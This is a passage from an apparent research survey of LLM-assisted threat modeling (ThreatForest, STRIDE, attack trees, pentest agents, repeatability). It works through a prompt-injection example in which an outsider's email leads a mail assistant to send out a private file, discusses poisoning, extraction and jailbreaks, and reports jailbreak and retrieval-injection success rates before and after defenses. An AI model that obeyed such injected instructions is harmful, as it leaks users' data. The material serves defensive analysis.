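Deterministic checks, also in ordinary code, follow the stages that use the main model. They confirm, for example, that every threat refers to a component found in the scan. If a check fails, the stage runs again. The checks catch missing fields and broken references, but a false threat in the right format will pass. Users can also correct the output at three points. The pipeline does not use STRIDE.

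One threat to a chatbot application was an insider with database permissions copying personal information from stored conversations. The attack tree had eight steps, including finding the right table, reading it and exporting the records. The recommended mitigation was to limit each part of the application to the tables it needs.

### The pipeline against a single call

Leo and colleagues ran both versions on seven sample cloud applications, including a travel-booking site and a healthcare analytics system. Both versions used Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, with the same tools for reading the code and the same output format. The single call had to produce the threats, trees, techniques and mitigations in one answer, with no checks or retries. Three model raters scored every item from 0 to 1, and a fourth model could confirm or lower their scores.

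| Average per application | Pipeline | Single call |
|---|---|---|
| Attack steps | 240 | 87 |
| Different ATT&CK techniques | 89 | about 29 |
| Share of ATT&CK's 14 tactics covered | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| Tree depth, lowest to highest application | 4.6 to 5.5 | 2.0 to 6.6 |
| Score for threat statements | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Score for attack trees | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Score for technique mapping | 0.29 | 0.63 |
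| Score for mitigations | 0.68 | 0.78 |
| Cost | $7.78 | $1.33 |
| Time | 9.2 minutes | 6.9 minutes |

Leo and colleagues describe a trade-off in which the pipeline gives broader and more uniform output, while the single call gives fewer items of equal or better quality.

This breadth is in the steps, but it may not extend to the threats. The pipeline produced exactly 12 threats for every application, which looks more like a quota than a response to each system's risks. Leo and colleagues do not report how many threats the single call listed, so it could be more or fewer than 12. The chatbot application had only nine trees for its 12 threats, so not every threat got its own tree.

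### Matching steps to ATT&CK

The low mapping score comes from stage 4, where ThreatForest uses a sentence transformer, ATTACK-BERT, to match each step to a technique. It picks the technique with the highest cosine similarity, if that similarity is at least 0.3. The raters accepted only 29 percent of the 1,683 resulting matches. They accepted 63 percent of the techniques that Sonnet named itself in the single call, and none of those identifiers were made up.

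When Leo and colleagues checked 1,585 steps, all but one had a technique above the threshold of 0.3, so nearly every step received a label, whether or not the catalog had a suitable one. Some steps were preconditions, warning signs for defenders, or the AND and OR nodes that join the branches, rather than attacks. In the chatbot example, the insider's existing database permissions were a precondition. ThreatForest labeled them "Serverless Execution", a technique for running code in the cloud, and the raters rejected the match.

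However, preconditions account for only about 100 of the 1,685 steps. Even if the raters rejected the labels on all of these, they accepted only about 31 percent of the rest. Many other steps were specific to one application or involved cloud services that ATT&CK covers poorly. The raters accepted the smallest share of matches for the meeting-transcription and manufacturing applications, at 20 and 21 percent, and the largest for the chatbot, at 44 percent.

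Raising the threshold would leave more steps blank, with 23 percent blank at 0.5 and 48 percent at 0.6. Leo and colleagues point out that this cannot correct the remaining labels. It could still raise the share of correct labels if the weakest matches are wrong most often, but Leo and colleagues do not report accuracy at the higher thresholds.

Wrong labels can also cause errors in the mitigations, because the pipeline writes one for each matched technique. A team could get advice about an attack that has little to do with the threat. This may be one reason the single call scored higher on mitigations, though Leo and colleagues did not test it.

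Each version generated its own attack steps, so the two mapping scores don't measure performance on the same steps, although the paper compares them as if they did. The single call generated far fewer steps and may have included only those that were easy to label. Replacing the matching model with Sonnet would probably help, but perhaps not enough to raise the pipeline's score from 0.29 to 0.63.

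The mapping errors also undermine two of the pipeline's apparent advantages, because the counts of techniques and tactics include wrong labels. If both versions labeled all their steps, the pipeline had about 70 acceptable labels per application (29 percent of 240) and the single call about 55 (63 percent of 87), a much smaller lead than 240 to 87. Tactic coverage is also a form of category coverage, so a high score is easy to get. A program that labeled 87 steps at random, with all 14 tactics equally likely, would have a (13/14)^87 chance of missing any particular tactic, or about 0.2 percent, so its expected coverage would be above 0.99.

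### More steps or more threats

As with the students' attack trees, a longer list of steps may not cover more threats. The three steps in the mail assistant's injection branch could become eight if the tree listed writing the message, choosing a subject line, getting past the spam filter and so on. The extra detail might suggest another place to stop the attack, but the threat would be the same. Some of the 240 steps are also repeats. Leo and colleagues note that ThreatForest's tree-drawing agents work separately, so the system models a stolen role twice if that role lets an attacker both steal data and gain privileges.

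The researchers had no reference list of threats, so they could not tell whether the pipeline missed fewer of them. The raters scored completeness, but they worked from the pipeline's own summary of the application. If the scan had overlooked a component, the raters would not have known about it either. One rater, instructed to penalize anything outside the application's declared technology, might even have marked down a single call's output for mentioning the component.

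The raters were also language models, from the same family as the model that wrote the threats. To check their scores, Leo and colleagues had a model from another family rescore 56 of the pipeline's items. Its grades were within one level of the originals on 97.6 percent of the graded judgments, but they were identical only about half the time. One level is 0.25, about three times the gap between the two versions on threat statements, so this agreement suggests that the scores are roughly right but can't confirm which version was better. Human experts were to review the scores afterwards, and the published figures do not depend on that review.

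In *Structured but Fragile*, Malacaria and Zhang (2026) asked models to choose and then judge security defenses in seven attack scenarios. Given an explicit attack graph and a stated objective, the models often chose well. They were less reliable as judges. They ranked a poor plan much higher when the researchers labeled it "optimal", and they moderately preferred their own plans. Self-preference should matter less in the ThreatForest comparison, since Sonnet wrote both sets of output, but differences in presentation could still have affected the scores.

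The experiment also provides little evidence about attack trees themselves, because both versions had to produce them. Their tree scores were close, at 0.64 for the pipeline (95 percent interval 0.60 to 0.68) and 0.59 for the single call, for which Leo and colleagues give no interval. The pipeline differed from the single call in several ways, including separate stages, checks, retries and the matching model, so it is unclear which of these produced the extra steps.

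### Unequal budgets

The pipeline cost almost six times as much as the single call and wrote nearly seven times as many output tokens. Some of its extra breadth may come from this extra spending. For the price of one pipeline run, a user could make five single calls, which at 87 steps each would produce 435 steps. Many of these would be duplicates, because the calls in this study ran at temperature 0, which makes a model's output nearly the same each time. To get more variety, an experimenter would have to raise the temperature or ask each new call for threats that the earlier ones had missed.

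Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, turns this objection into a rule for judging systems in which several model calls exchange information. Such a system gets credit for a gain only if it beats a baseline that used at least as many resources. A baseline that did as well or better with the same resources or fewer is enough to rule out a gain.

Under this rule, the pipeline's lead in attack steps is inconclusive, because the single call had a much smaller budget. If the model raters were right, the single call's lead on threat statements and mitigations is evidence against the pipeline, because the single call achieved it with the smaller budget.

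The choice of baseline often changes the result. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reviewed nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a multi-agent system had beaten a single answer from one model. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the single model could also give several answers. In one of the studies, a single answer was right 67.0 percent of the time on average, five agents that debated reached 71.5 percent, and a majority vote among five answers without debate reached 74.7 percent. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar pattern for three model families. With equal budgets for thinking tokens, single agents matched or beat groups on questions that require several steps of reasoning.

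Exam questions have one right answer, so voting across repeated runs can remove errors. Voting on threats would remove the unusual ones that only one run found. Merging the lists would keep those threats, but also every run's mistakes. Repeated calls may therefore help less with threat modeling than with exam questions.

### Evidence from penetration testing

Penetration testing, in which a tester tries to break into a system with permission, is a useful comparison because success is easy to check. *Baselines Before Architecture* (Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary, July 2026) tested Codex, OpenAI's general coding agent, on 104 deliberately vulnerable web applications, each with a hidden code that the agent had to retrieve. Codex ran on GPT-5 with its default prompt and with two prompts written for security work.

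| Prompt | Solved, first run | Solved, second run | Solved in either run | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 70 | 70 | 81 | $27.71 |
| Detailed security task prompt | 64 | 58 | 68 | $32.81 |
| Security system prompt | 60 | 68 | 75 | $32.28 |

Runs with either security prompt cost more and solved fewer applications. This is weak evidence that such prompts do harm, because each prompt was run only twice and the two runs of the system prompt differed by eight, but it gives no sign that they help. A developer who adds security instructions to a capable model should not assume that they improve anything.

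Dhakal and colleagues also compared plain Codex with the published scores of two specialized systems that used similar models.

| Specialized system and model | Its score | Plain agent, average run | Plain agent, either of two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPTA, GPT-5 | 76.9% | 67.3% | 77.9% |
| PentestGPT V2, GPT-5.2 | 85.0% | 79.8% | 88.5% |

The specialized systems did better than an average plain run, but two plain runs did better than either system. However, the two plain runs with GPT-5 cost about $55, compared with $21.38 for MAPTA, so the budget objection also counts against the plain agent here. MAPTA's extra structure seems to have saved money, even though it did not reach more applications than two plain runs.

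A newer model made more difference than either. With GPT-5.5, plain Codex averaged 92.3 percent, though under a higher spending limit. Most of its successes cost no more than the old limit allowed, and these alone would have put it ahead of both specialized systems in the table.

An older experiment suggests that weak models gain the most from a fixed structure. *Guided Reasoning in LLM-Driven Penetration Testing Using Structured Attack Trees* (Nakano, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2025) compared a fixed tree of tasks based on ATT&CK with an earlier tool that let the model write its own. On 103 subtasks, the fixed tree raised Llama-3-8B's success rate from 13.5 to 71.8 percent. GPT-4's rate rose only from 75.7 to 78.6 percent, a difference of three subtasks, and the main benefit for that model was needing about a third as many queries.

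In these tests, an agent that retrieves a hidden code has clearly succeeded, so researchers can combine the successes from several runs without adding any false ones. Threat modeling has no such check, so somebody would have to review each threat that an extra run added to the list.

### Structure taken from the code

In *ACaM*, Santra, Kirat and colleagues (November 2026) found a clearer benefit from a different kind of structure. They examined 24 AI agents, 14 of which had hidden data leaks they had planted. The task was to determine what each part of an agent could do, such as read a password or send data outside. The researchers had labeled the correct answers by hand for 19 such properties.

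| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Language model with the source code | 0.814 |
| Program that traces data through the code, no language model | 0.934 |
| Both combined | 0.983 |

The budget objection is weak here, because the combined method cost $0.489 per agent for these properties and an average run of the language model alone cost $0.424. The model's score of 0.814 is also generous, because Santra and colleagues tried six prompting strategies on two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, and kept the best of the 12 results for each agent. Running all 12 would have cost about $5 per agent.

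The combined method scored 0.980 at reconstructing the planted leaks, and Sonnet alone scored 0.903. The language models usually identified the secret and the place where it left the agent, but they failed to give the full path between the two 40 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for the combined method. A similar model might identify that the mail assistant can read private files and send mail, but fail to trace how a file gets from the private files into an outgoing email.

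The same team chose the properties, labeled the answers and planted the leaks, which may have favored their method. Even so, the size of the gap suggests that a model benefits from structure that contains facts about the system. The program supplied data paths that the language model would otherwise have had to work out, and the program alone did better than the model. The six STRIDE categories contain no facts about a particular agent's code, so they may not help as much. A data flow diagram generated from the code would be closer to what the program supplied.

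## Whether structure makes the results repeatable

Poor repeatability was one of Shostack's complaints about brainstorming at Microsoft, and STRIDE-per-element was partly a response to it. With a language model, "repeatable" can refer to three things:

- **Format:** every run produces the same kind of document, such as 18 threats with a mitigation for each.
- **Categories:** every run covers the same categories, such as three threats for each letter of STRIDE.
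- **Threats:** every run lists the same specific threats.

A scaffold can keep the format and categories the same across runs while the threats change. No published experiment appears to have compared the threats from repeated runs with and without STRIDE, so there is only indirect evidence on whether STRIDE makes them more repeatable.

### Same form, different threats

*AegisShield* evaluated its tool by running it 30 times on each of 15 case studies. Each run produced exactly three threats per STRIDE category, so all 450 runs had the same format and category coverage. The tool's threat descriptions also varied less in length than the experts' did. The thesis presents this standardization as an advantage where repeatability matters.

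It is less clear whether the threats themselves repeat. Only 71 of the 8,100 threats were duplicates across runs, but that count seems to be based on wording, so many of the others could be the same threat phrased differently. The comparison with experts is more informative. A run counted as successful if at least one of its threats had a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more to an expert's threat. In three of the case studies all 30 runs succeeded, but in one about connected devices in the energy sector only 19 did. If two of those 30 runs were picked at random, one would succeed and the other fail 48 percent of the time. Even 30 successes out of 30 wouldn't prove that the threats repeat, because a different threat could match each time.

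Leo and colleagues found that tree depth varied less with ThreatForest. This is also a matter of format, since depth is only the length of the longest path from the root to a leaf.

### Measuring the overlap

The overlap measure introduced earlier (shared threats divided by distinct threats) is called the Jaccard index. For two lists of threats *A* and *B*, it is

J(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|.

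Suppose two runs on the mail assistant each list 18 threats, three per STRIDE category, and have six threats in common. The format and categories match, but the Jaccard index is 6 / (18 + 18 − 6) = 0.20.

A quota can raise the overlap index without making the model more consistent. For the student who got 20 threats from ChatGPT on one run and 44 on another, the index could be at most 20/44, or 0.45, even if the longer list contained all of the shorter one. With two lists of 18 threats, it could reach 1.

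A scaffold can also raise the index by narrowing the search. Suppose a model can generate 60 plausible threats to a system and each run lists 18 of them at random. Two runs would share 18 × 18 / 60 = 5.4 threats on average, for an index of about 0.18. If a scaffold confined the model to 30 of the 60, two runs would share 10.8 on average and the index would rise to about 0.43, but the other 30 threats would never appear.

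### Ten answers to the same question

Pourhanifeh and colleagues directly tested repeated sampling with STRIDE, though only for labeling threats. In half of their 52 configurations, the model classified each of the six 5G threats ten times. They set the temperature to 0.7, so the answers could vary. They counted a category as chosen if it appeared in at least five of the ten answers.

Some answers contained no usable label. The table groups the published rates of invalid answers by model size.

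| Model size | Configurations | Average invalid rate | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 14 | 4% | 0% to 42% |
| 3 billion | 6 | 14% | 0% to 40% |
| 1 billion | 6 | 32% | 10% to 70% |

The invalid answers included blanks, labels from outside STRIDE and explanations that contradicted the chosen label. So listing the six categories in the prompt did not reliably get the smallest models even to answer in the required format. No model replied that it could not tell.

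The effect of the prompt was hard to predict. Adding solved examples raised the share of invalid answers from 10 to 70 percent for the general 1-billion-parameter model with standard chat formatting, but lowered it from 40 to 12 percent for the general 3-billion-parameter model without that formatting. The 8-billion-parameter cybersecurity model gave no invalid answers when the prompt had both examples and chat formatting, but 42 percent of its answers were invalid without the formatting.

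Pourhanifeh and colleagues report that the smaller models often switched between categories and that the stronger 8-billion-parameter configurations were more stable. They give no figure for agreement between runs, and their 50 percent rule hides some of the disagreement. A category that appears in six of ten answers counts the same as one that appears in all ten, but in the first case two answers picked at random would agree about the category only 47 percent of the time.

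Every prompt named the STRIDE categories, so these results can't show whether the labels would have varied more without them. Large current models probably make far fewer formatting errors than these small ones, and ordinary code can reject a badly formatted answer and rerun the prompt. It is harder to check with code whether a well-formatted threat would have appeared on another run.

### Two outputs for the same bank

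*Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* reports enough numbers to roughly estimate how much two outputs overlap in a real threat-modeling task. On the banking application with 63 known vulnerabilities, ThreMoLIA covered 54 with some project documents and 52 with more, and the merged outputs covered 58. If the merged outputs include every vulnerability that either one covered, the two had 54 + 52 − 58 = 48 in common, and their Jaccard index was 48/58, or 0.83.

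That is a high overlap, but it doesn't measure how closely two individual runs agree. The researchers ran each configuration three times and scored the aggregated results, which smooths out some of the variation between runs. The different documents probably lowered the overlap. The figure also counts only threats that matched a known vulnerability, and the rest of the two lists may have had much less in common.

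The same numbers can be used to estimate how many vulnerabilities both outputs missed. Ecologists estimate the fish in a pond by catching some, marking and releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. This is called capture–recapture. If the two catches contain *n*₁ and *n*₂ fish and *m* fish are in both, the estimated total is

*N* = *n*₁*n*₂ / *m*.

Here that gives 54 × 52 / 48 = 58.5 vulnerabilities. The application has at least 63, including five that both outputs missed. Someone without the answer key would conclude from the estimate that the merged list of 58 was practically complete.

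The formula assumes that every vulnerability is equally easy to find and that the two outputs find them independently. Of the 63 vulnerabilities, the first output missed 9 and the second missed 11, including five that both missed. If the misses were independent, the outputs would have 9 × 11 / 63 = 1.6 misses in common on average, and five or more less than 1 percent of the time. The outputs therefore seem to tend to miss the same vulnerabilities. The model may have lacked the relevant knowledge, or some of the five may be coding mistakes that no design document would reveal. Either way, two lists that agree can look more complete than they are.

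### Consistent misses

Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection*, measured consistency on a related task, finding flaws in source code. They tested six models on four WordPress plugins, each with one known flaw, using five prompts. They ran each model three times on each of the 20 combinations of plugin and prompt. A combination counts as consistent if the model found the flaw in all three runs or in none.

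One of the four flaws was missed by every model in all 90 attempts. The plugin with this flaw makes the user's input safe, then alters it in a way that makes it dangerous again. Models that examined this code saw the safety step and concluded that no attack was possible. Missing the flaw every time counts as perfect consistency, so the last column excludes this plugin.

| Model | Flaw found | Consistent | Consistent on the other three plugins |
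|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48% | 95% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 85% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63% | 75% | 67% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 48% | 75% | 67% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 35% | 50% | 33% |
| Qwen 3 Coder Next | 37% | 50% | 33% |

Three tosses of a coin all agree 25 percent of the time, so the Qwen models' 33 percent is not much better than chance.

Gemini was the most consistent model, but much of its consistency came from missing the same flaws each time. It found the flaw in 9 of its 19 consistent combinations and missed it in the other 10. Claude was less consistent but found more flaws.

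A model's average can also stay the same while its individual results change between runs. Qwen 3.5 found the flaw in exactly 35 percent of combinations on every run, but in half of the combinations it found the flaw on some runs and missed it on others. In *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026), five repeats of an exam on Scrum, a project-management method, gave scores within 1.6 percentage points of each other for every model and prompt. The scores are dependable, but by themselves they don't show that a model gave the same answer to each question every time. Similarly, a threat-modeling benchmark that repeats its runs but reports only average coverage wouldn't show whether a model found the same threats each time.

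Neef and colleagues tested prompts ranging from "Find vuln." to a detailed role with a four-step workflow. The workflow made little difference to how many flaws the models found overall, but naming the right type of flaw helped. They do not report consistency separately for each prompt, so it is unclear whether the workflow made the results more repeatable.

### Why temperature 0 does not settle the matter

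The same prompt often produces different answers even at temperature 0, where a model should always choose the most probable next token. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference on the provider's computers can change which one the model chooses, and the rest of the answer can then differ too.

Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence*, tested whether three models from 2024, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2, gave repeatable results. The models extracted facts from long reports on attacks, such as which group was responsible and which vulnerabilities it exploited. In a separate task, they had to supply such facts from memory, given a group's name and description. Mezzi and colleagues repeated each request ten times at temperature 0 with the same random seed, and the scores still varied. The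 intervals for the average score were at most about 0.03 wide for extraction and 0.06 for recall, though single runs must have varied somewhat more.

Extraction may have been more repeatable than the memory task because the answers were in the text. Listing threats is closer to the memory task, at least when the system description is short. If that explanation is right, a scaffold that supplies facts about the system might improve repeatability more than one that supplies only category names, though nobody seems to have tested this.

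Some of the most consistent results were also the worst. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2 scored 0.00 at recalling which vulnerabilities a group had exploited, with no measurable variation.

*Agentic Security* (2026) explains why small differences add up in tools that act in many steps. Two customers of a penetration-testing tool had scanned unchanged code twice and got different numbers of findings. If a run involves *L* sampled decisions, and each has a probability of at most *κ* of repeating in a second run, the probability that the two runs match throughout is at most *κ*^*L*. With *κ* = 0.99, that limit is 0.37 for 100 decisions and 0.007 for 500.

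The paper argues that removing decisions from the model helps far more than lowering the temperature. The formula doesn't fully support that. Halving the chance of a different outcome at each decision has almost the same effect as halving the number of decisions, and either one raises the chance of repeating a result from 0.37 to about 0.61. But a scaffold can change the number of decisions, in either direction. A loop in ordinary code removes the model's choice of the order in which to consider the mail assistant's 34 cells. The loop also produces 34 answers instead of one, which adds many decisions about wording and content.

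*Agentic Security* recommends aiming for stable findings instead of identical runs. It suggests removing duplicates by comparing content hashes (short codes computed from the text), sorting the findings by a fixed rule and taking severity ratings from a lookup table. These steps make reports easier to compare, but an ordinary hash changes when a single word does. Two descriptions of the same threat, such as "an outsider's email makes the assistant send a file" and "a malicious message causes file theft", would therefore count as separate findings.

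Two teams would describe the same system in different words, so their results could differ even if a model always gave the same answer to the same prompt. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) borrow a distinction from psychological testing between test–retest reliability, which is agreement between repeated uses of the same test, and parallel-forms reliability, which is agreement between different versions of it. Temperature affects test–retest reliability but does nothing about differences in wording.

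Mikaelson and colleagues asked models to choose between a sure payment and a gamble, repeating the question many times and rewording it in dozens of ways. OpenAI's models generally gave more consistent answers across both repetitions and rewordings from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6, and the answers of GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 hardly changed under most rewordings. This is encouraging, but the researchers attribute the improvement to newer models increasingly choosing the option with the higher expected value, and there is no comparable formula for listing threats.

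### When to merge the runs instead

Variation between runs can be useful to someone looking for threats, because merging the runs can turn up more of them. In Neef and colleagues' counts, Qwen 3.5 found the flaw in 7 of the 20 combinations on each run and had mixed results in 10, so it must have found the flaw at least once in 11 to 13 of them. By the same reasoning, Claude's three runs together found it in 15, compared with an average of 12.7 for one run. Those 15 were all the combinations except the ones for the plugin on which every model failed. Gemini's three runs together found it in only 10, barely more than one run did. After merging, one of the least consistent models had therefore found the flaw in more combinations than the most consistent one.

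Merging also keeps mistakes, and there could be many here. The 360 reports contained more than 1,600 findings, and Neef and colleagues checked only whether the known flaw was among them. They advise repeating runs but warn that validating all the findings could become infeasible. Merging makes most sense when missing a threat would do serious harm and somebody has time to review the extra findings.

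A fixed format is still useful for comparing and merging lists, but it can be applied after the search. For the mail assistant, a team could run one prompt organized by STRIDE, another that asks how an outsider could steal a file, and a third with no method, then have a model put the merged threats into one table. The table would have the same format every time, and the search wouldn't be limited to one set of categories. Different prompts may also have fewer misses in common than repeated runs of one prompt, though variety has limits, as shown by the flaw that six models missed across five prompts.

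Repeatability matters more when a team compares threat models over time. If a threat disappears from the list after a system update, the team needs to know whether the update removed the threat or the language model just left it out on this run. Checking each threat on the old list against the new design would be a better way to find out than generating a new list at temperature 0.

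## Whether STRIDE and attack trees can express threats to AI systems

If a method can't express a threat, a team may miss that threat no matter how many runs it merges. Critics say STRIDE has this problem with AI systems, and several have proposed extensions or replacements. They rely mostly on argument and worked examples, and they often confuse two questions: whether an analyst who already knows about an attack can record it under one of STRIDE's six categories, and whether the categories would lead an analyst who has never heard of the attack to think of it.

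### One injection, four categories

Suppose an outsider sends a message with a hidden instruction for the mail assistant to send back the budget file. When the user later asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the assistant reads the message, opens the file and mails it to the outsider. An analyst could record this attack in at least four of the 34 cells.

| What the analyst names | Element | Category |
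|---|---|---|
| The assistant takes the outsider's text for an order from the user | User | Spoofing |
| The text changes what the assistant does | Assistant | Tampering |
| The outsider gets the benefit of the user's permissions | Assistant | Elevation of privilege |
| A private file leaves the system | Mail from the assistant to the outsider | Information disclosure |

Spoofing describes the cause, a mistake about who is giving orders. Tampering and elevation of privilege describe the mechanism, and information disclosure describes the effect. Spoofing and tampering fit only loosely, because the outsider may have used a real name and the message arrived unchanged, so ordinary checks on the sender and the message would both pass.

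Published classifications differ in the same way. The table in Sophos' *Unravelling the attack surface of AI systems* lists prompt injection under both spoofing and tampering, while its text mentions spoofing and information disclosure. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026), about a standard way to connect models to tools, lists prompt injection only as tampering. In *LLM in the Middle*, Moia, Sanz and colleagues (2025) classify a malicious email to an agent as tampering, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege, but a malicious web page as only the first three. Such confusion also arises outside AI. In the 5G tests, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy gave eavesdropping three labels because they also counted what an attacker could do next.

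The overlap matters most when someone chooses a defense by category. People usually defend against spoofing by authenticating the sender and against tampering by checking that nobody altered the message, but neither would stop this attack. An analyst who called it elevation of privilege would be more likely to reduce the assistant's permissions, and one who called it information disclosure might restrict outgoing mail.

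A single STRIDE category can also be too broad for a developer. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), an audit of the software that runs agents, divides tampering into two kinds. In one, an attacker's text enters the prompt and the model treats it as an instruction. In the other, the attacker's data reaches the component that runs tools or loads skills. Different code handles each kind, so a developer has to fix them in different places.

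### Poisoning, extraction and jailbreaking

In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from. Moia and colleagues classify it as spoofing, tampering and denial of service when someone poses as a legitimate user to plant bad data in public sources, and as tampering, information disclosure and denial of service when someone alters training data stored at the company. Sophos classifies poisoning as tampering. These classifications are all reasonable, but none of the eleven elements in the mail assistant's diagram is a store of training data, so no cell covers poisoning it. The diagram shows the running product, and the language model was trained before that product existed. An analyst would have to add the model's supplier and its data to the diagram, and would probably do so only if they already had poisoning in mind.

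There is less disagreement about model extraction, in which an attacker uses a model's answers to many queries to build a copy of it. Sophos and Moia et al. both classify it as information disclosure. However, the attacker may need only ordinary access, and no single answer reveals the model, so an analyst who checks whether one answer reveals a secret could wrongly record that there is no information disclosure threat.

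In jailbreaking, a user gets a model to produce something its developer has forbidden. *STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) classifies this as elevation of privilege. The classification fits if the developer's rules for the model count as access rules, though the user may gain no new account, file or tool.

Older attacks on image classifiers raised the same difficulty. The 2020 Embrace The Red post *Threat modeling a machine learning system* describes an analysis of a program that recognizes huskies. Most machine-learning attacks were easy to map to STRIDE, but attacks that alter an image slightly to make the program misclassify it were not. The post's main text calls these attacks spoofing, while its appendix calls a similar attack tampering. A Microsoft list of machine-learning failures records whether each attack breaks a traditional access rule. A post on the Shostack + Friends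 Blog uses the first example, noise added to an X-ray image, to argue that people need a diagram to decide this, because the answer depends on where in the system the attacker adds the noise.

### STRIDE as a list of violated properties

The argument for keeping STRIDE is that its categories name violated security properties, and new techniques still violate the same properties. Attackers had many ways to make a program disclose data before prompt injection, and STRIDE covers them all with one category. In 2020 the Shostack + Friends Blog compared STRIDE with a catalog of 78 machine-learning risks from the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning. Both help people work out what can go wrong, but the catalog is more like a library, while STRIDE is a memory aid or prompt. On this view, an analyst who needs to learn about prompt injection should read a catalog, because STRIDE's six categories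 can't be expected to replace one.

Microsoft took a similar approach when it first wrote guidance for AI. *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019) added material on AI threats and defenses to the company's existing threat-modeling practice.

Moia and colleagues tested the idea on a larger scale. They collected attacks and defenses from 198 publications, then applied STRIDE to four settings: training a model for a chatbot, a chatbot on a user's device, a cloud application and an agent. They kept the six categories but explained them in terms of language models. For example, tampering includes changes to training data and to documents that the model retrieves, and information disclosure includes personal data that the model memorized in training. They assigned every risk in their tables to at least one STRIDE category.

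That shows a wide range of known attacks can fit the categories, but the letters do little to distinguish them. In the table for the agent, 8 of the 11 risks have more than one letter, and 9 include tampering. Three of the risks (impersonating the agent, missing logs and the malicious email) together cover all six categories, so a list of only those three would have 100 percent category coverage. Some labels also stretch the original meaning. For example, Moia and colleagues use repudiation for a user who cannot deny what an impersonator did, which is closer to the opposite of its usual meaning.

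The exercise also provides little evidence about finding threats, because the researchers had already collected the attacks from the literature. They left out what they call alignment-related threats, such as a model that produces hate speech. The argument from properties is therefore strongest for recording known attacks that have an attacker and violate a clear security property. Microsoft's tool missed all ten vulnerabilities in a bank's AI feature, but this is weak evidence against the argument because the tool applied the categories through a fixed library.

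### Two frameworks called STRIDE-AI

Other researchers keep STRIDE's letters but redefine them for machine learning. Mauri and Damiani published one version in *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* (2022), and Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz published a separate one in 2026. Both versions are called STRIDE-AI.

| STRIDE category | Property that must hold, in Mauri and Damiani | Category in Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz |
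|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | People can verify that the model produced an output | Model impersonation |
| Tampering | Unauthorized third parties cannot change or add to information used or produced in the model's life cycle | Data or model poisoning |
| Repudiation | Nobody can deny that the model produced an output | Provenance loss |
| Information disclosure | Using the model exposes only its input and output | Model inversion (recovering training data) |
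| Denial of service | The model gives useful outputs, clearly different from random noise | Resource exhaustion |
| Elevation of privilege | Only authorized parties can give the model inputs and receive its outputs | Alignment bypass |

In Mauri and Damiani's method, the analyst first lists the assets a project produces and uses at each stage, including raw data, labels, settings and trained models. The analyst then uses failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method, to work out what each asset is for and how it could fail. One suggested question is how the asset could perform an unintended function. Even someone who has never heard of prompt injection could naturally answer that the mail assistant might follow instructions in a message. Finally, the analyst works out which property each failure violates, and that property determines the STRIDE category.

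The new definitions can be precise enough to test. Take the one for the confidentiality of training data. Let *F* be a model trained on a data set *f*. Replace one entry *e* with a random entry *r*, and train a second model *F′* on

*f* − {*e*} + {*r*}.

The data set is confidential if, for every entry *e*, someone learns no more about *e* from observing *F* than from observing *F′*. A nearest-neighbor model does not meet this definition because it answers each query with the label of the closest training example. It therefore has to contain the training set, and anyone who receives the model also receives the data.

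Mauri and Damiani illustrate their method with a system that predicts equipment failures at solar plants. Their tree for tampering with the training data has two branches, adding false readings and switching the labels on genuine ones. The analyst can remove the first branch because devices at the plants sign each reading. The second remains because another system adds the labels later, so the signatures don't protect them. The analyst found this threat, which is specific to machine learning, by combining STRIDE's tampering category with a tree and a description of where the data comes from. But this is one example chosen by the method's designers, who didn't have a second group analyze the same system with ordinary STRIDE.

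Redefining STRIDE creates its own problems, as the table shows. In the 2026 version, a user who is allowed to query a model and jailbreaks it has committed alignment bypass. In the 2022 version, the same user is an authorized party, so it is unclear which property the jailbreak violates. Some of the 2022 entries are also strained. Mauri and Damiani list denial of service as the threat to a project's requirements, though they know of no direct attacks on requirements and mention only legal trouble from defective ones. A developer who tells a language model to "use STRIDE-AI" should therefore paste in the intended definitions, or the model may use either version.

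Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz also ran an experiment on a customer-service chatbot that read customers' emails. They built it on Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, an open-weight model from 2024. They wrote 50 hostile prompts, ten for each of five kinds of attack, and ran each prompt three times. Two reviewers judged whether each attack had worked.

| Attack | Success before defenses | Success after defenses |
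|---|---|---|
| Direct jailbreak | 70% | 10% |
| Instructions split across an email | 90% | 20% |
| Manipulated context | 80% | 15% |
| Role-play | 85% | 20% |
| Injection through retrieved documents | 75% | 10% |
| Overall | 80% | 15% |

The defenses were to strip formatting from retrieved documents and to put retrieved text between markers that identify it as an email. (Each row covers 30 attempts, and 85 percent of 30 is 25.5, so some of the percentages must be rounded or come from a different count.)

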